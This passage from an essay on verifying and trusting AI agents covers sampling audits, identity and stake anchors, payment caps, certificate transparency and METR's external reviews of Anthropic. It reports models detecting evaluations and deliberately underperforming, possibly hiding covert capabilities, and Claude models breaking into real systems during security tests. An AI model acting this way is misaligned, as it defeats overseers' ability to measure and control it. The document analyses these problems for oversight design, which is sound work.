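The rule assumes that the people recognise every failure they see. If they miss half, the limit doubles to 2%. Recchia and colleagues found that freelancers tended to accept GPT-4's wrong answers, which suggests that missed failures are a realistic worry.

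It also assumes that C works the same way whether or not anyone is checking. Suppose C recognises nine out of ten checks and performs perfectly on those. Only about 30 of the 300 clean checks are then evidence about its ordinary work, so the limit rises from 1% to 10%. If C recognises every check, clean checks provide no evidence about its ordinary work, however many there are. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which leading models detected evaluations or deliberately did worse on them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, lists as a limitation that the models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes.

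The clinic can largely avoid this problem by drawing the sample after C has filed a month's claims, so that C can't know while filing which claims people will read. This doesn't help with a certificate that C needs before it starts work, or with mistakes that nobody can undo, such as sending a patient's records to the wrong person. Such mistakes may also be too rare for sampling. To show that C leaks fewer than one record in 100,000, people would need to check about 300,000 records and find no leaks.

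### Someone who answers for the agent

If the clinic can't verify in advance that C is reliable, it can look for someone who will bear the loss when C fails, or limit that loss. The table compares five approaches, two of which only identify who is involved.

| Anchor | Main cost | Privacy | Honest newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity bound to a principal | Checking documents | The registry learns who runs each agent | Shuts out people without accepted documents |
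| Proof of personhood | Enrolling each person | Enrolment may involve biometric data, but services need not learn names | Open to anyone who can enrol |
| Stake that can be forfeited | Money that the owner can't use elsewhere | Works with a pseudonym | Shuts out people without capital |
| Cap on value at risk | Jobs refused or made smaller | A public record of payments may reveal business relationships | Can start with small jobs |
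| Legal liability | Insurance and disputes | Someone must be able to identify the operator | Insurers may charge them more |

To bind C to a principal, a registry checks the legal registration of the company that runs C, and the company signs C's credentials with its own key. Douceur's result implies that strangers can't create this kind of outside knowledge by exchanging messages. Customers then know whom to sue and which endorsements come from the same principal and should count as one. However, if C's developer can register companies for $100 each, it can get forty principals for $4,000.

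Proof of personhood establishes only that an account belongs to a living person who has no other account. World, a project that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises and compares the results with those of earlier applicants. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting such data in Spain. A less intrusive proposal, the pseudonym party, gives one token to each person who attends a gathering at a fixed hour, since nobody can be in two places at once. Neither method stops people from renting out their accounts. If forty people would do it for $20 each, forty endorsements would cost $800.

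Identifying agents can expose the people who use them as well as those who sell their services. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes someone who asks an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. That request reveals far more than a list of the airline websites they visited, and services that could link all of a person's agents would learn even more. Often a service needs to know only that an agent has permission to act, and confirming this doesn't always require the name of the person who gave permission. A registry could therefore require a name from the company selling C's services and let individual buyers stay anonymous.

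A stake is a deposit that C's operator loses if C misbehaves. It deters theft if the deposit, multiplied by the chance of losing it, is larger than what C could gain by stealing. If C could steal $10,000 and the clinic could prove it half the time, the deposit would have to exceed $20,000. Somebody also has to decide whether C misbehaved, and if another model decides, the deposit is only as good an anchor as that model's judgment.

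Vouchers can also put up money, as in credit networks and the Trust* scheme. *TrustDavis*, by DeFigueiredo and Barr, limits each voucher's liability to a stated sum and lets an unknown newcomer get a member's endorsement by leaving a deposit with that member. In one example, a buyer protects a $150 purchase with guarantees of $100 and $50 from different members, plus another $50 in case one guarantor refuses to pay. Guarantors charge for taking the risk. On the paper's assumptions, a buyer would pay up to $30 to insure $150 worth of suspiciously cheap shirts. The system also needs protection against buyers who falsely claim that the seller cheated them.

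Legal liability works like a stake that nobody has to deposit in advance. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Responsibility is harder to assign when agents hire other agents. Flanagan notes that it helps to know which parties took part, what authority each had and what each did. A court can't recover money that the operator doesn't have, so the clinic might insist on insurance, though no payment can make leaked medical records private again.

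### Capping the loss

A buyer can also limit its potential losses. AgentValve, a system by Zhang and colleagues, applies maximum flow to payments. The capacity of each arrow in the trust graph is a sum of money, and the first arrows come from a few agents the designers assume are honest.

1. The buyer finds one or more paths to the seller with enough spare capacity to cover the price.
2. A smart contract makes the payment and reserves that capacity, so that no other payment can use it.
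3. If the buyer is satisfied, the contract releases the capacity and adds the price to a direct arrow from buyer to seller. If the buyer reports a failure, the contract destroys the reserved capacity.

If the arrows from honest agents to all the agents that C's developer controls add up to $20, honest buyers can have at most $20 at risk with those agents at any moment. In tests, this limit stayed the same with 10,000 false identities, while a rule based on the number or value of good reports would have put 10,000 times as much at risk. A new seller can buy its first capacity with a non-refundable fee of the same amount, so a thief who pays $10 to steal $10 breaks even.

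However, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the limit applies to losses at a single moment, not over time. C could do honest jobs to gain capacity for a larger theft. If the buyer hasn't reported a failure by the deadline, the contract releases the capacity and C can use it again. The clinic would often miss that deadline because insurers take so long to reject claims. Malicious buyers can also do damage by paying for jobs and falsely reporting failures. If paths can have up to six links, each dollar they pay to honest sellers could destroy up to five dollars of capacity between honest agents.

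The cap would also block many honest payments today. Zhang and colleagues built a trust graph of 1,055 accounts from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments of up to about $12. Even with generous limits on the paths, only half went through, mostly because the graph had too little capacity. Nearly all went through on denser artificial graphs. A simple payment costs about 4 to 21 cents to process, which is high for a market where Ramji and colleagues found a median payment of one cent.

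### Certificate authorities

The web has relied on chains of trust since the 1990s. When someone visits their bank's website, the browser receives a certificate in which a certificate authority, usually a company, confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to that web address. Another authority may have certified the first one, and the chain ends at a root authority that the browser's maker chose in advance, though most visitors have never heard of any of these authorities.

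This design was weak because any authority could vouch for any address. In July 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Attackers used the Google certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar had passed its audits. It discovered the break-in that month and revoked the false certificates it found, but it didn't warn the public. The attack came to light in late August, when a user in Iran reported a warning from Google's browser, Chrome. Chrome contained its own list of the keys Google used, an anchor that didn't depend on DigiNotar.

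Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt in September. The Dutch government, which had used DigiNotar's certificates, had to replace them quickly. An AI market that relied on one testing company would face the same problem, because withdrawing trust from the company would also remove the reason to trust every agent it had passed.

Google engineers proposed a repair called Certificate Transparency, which Chrome has required for all new certificates since 2018:

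1. The authority submits each new certificate to public logs.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed promise to publish the certificate, usually within a day.
3. The browser rejects any certificate that comes without such promises.
4. The owner of a web address watches the logs for certificates that it never requested.

A log operator can't quietly delete an entry, because the log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains. Changing any entry changes that final hash. To prove that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries, the operator has to supply only about 30 hashes, since 2³⁰ is roughly a billion. Anyone can also check that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

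The logs make false certificates hard to hide, though they don't prevent them. In 2015, Google used the logs to discover that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued certificates for google.com without permission. Chrome later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

The testing company could publish its verdicts in a similar log. If customers rejected any verdict that wasn't in it, a developer could not hide a string of failures behind one pass, and customers could see when the company withdrew a pass. But Certificate Transparency works well because Google knows which certificates it has requested and can recognise a false one immediately. Nobody has a list of which agents are really fit, so a log would expose forged or hidden verdicts but not honest mistakes.

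### Outside review of a developer

AI companies use their own models to assess their models, and outsiders can see little of the evidence. Anthropic, for example, included a review by its own model Claude in a risk report. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how outside scrutiny can help. Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and an AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three such incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic came across them while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator.

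Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. It found no further incidents as serious as the four. This search was far more thorough, but if Claude has a blind spot, it could have missed the same kind of incident every time. Even if people reread a random 3,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts and found nothing that Claude had missed, Claude could still have missed up to about 9,200 incidents, by the 3/*n* rule.

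In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also assessed Anthropic's overall argument that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Their best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

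A conclusion that depends on models having limited capabilities becomes weaker as models become more capable. It also depends on measuring capabilities correctly, which is difficult if a model can hide them. Anthropic accepts that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The review is therefore good evidence about the strength of Anthropic's written argument, but not an independent test of the models.

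METR has since gained much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access like that of its own employees. Anthropic said it can't publish all the relevant information, because some is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so evaluators would examine it and publish their reasoned conclusions. The company shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

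Deeper access does not necessarily give the public more to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day, estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Readers who rely on the conclusions have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see.

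Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this role. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR has only about 35 employees, accepts free use of AI companies' models but not their money, and has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at those companies. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. The article is polemical, and METR's willingness to criticise the risk report is evidence that it doesn't simply do what the company wants. But an evaluator that can lose its access has some reason to be lenient, much like a rating agency that can lose a customer.

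Even a regulator with full legal powers would have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, whereas auditors normally check a company's claims against an agreed standard (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Good results on alignment tests are hard to interpret, because training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgments, and so wants the evidence published. Publishing it would let other researchers check METR's reasoning, but would also expose some of the information that Anthropic shares privately with evaluators to avoid making it public.
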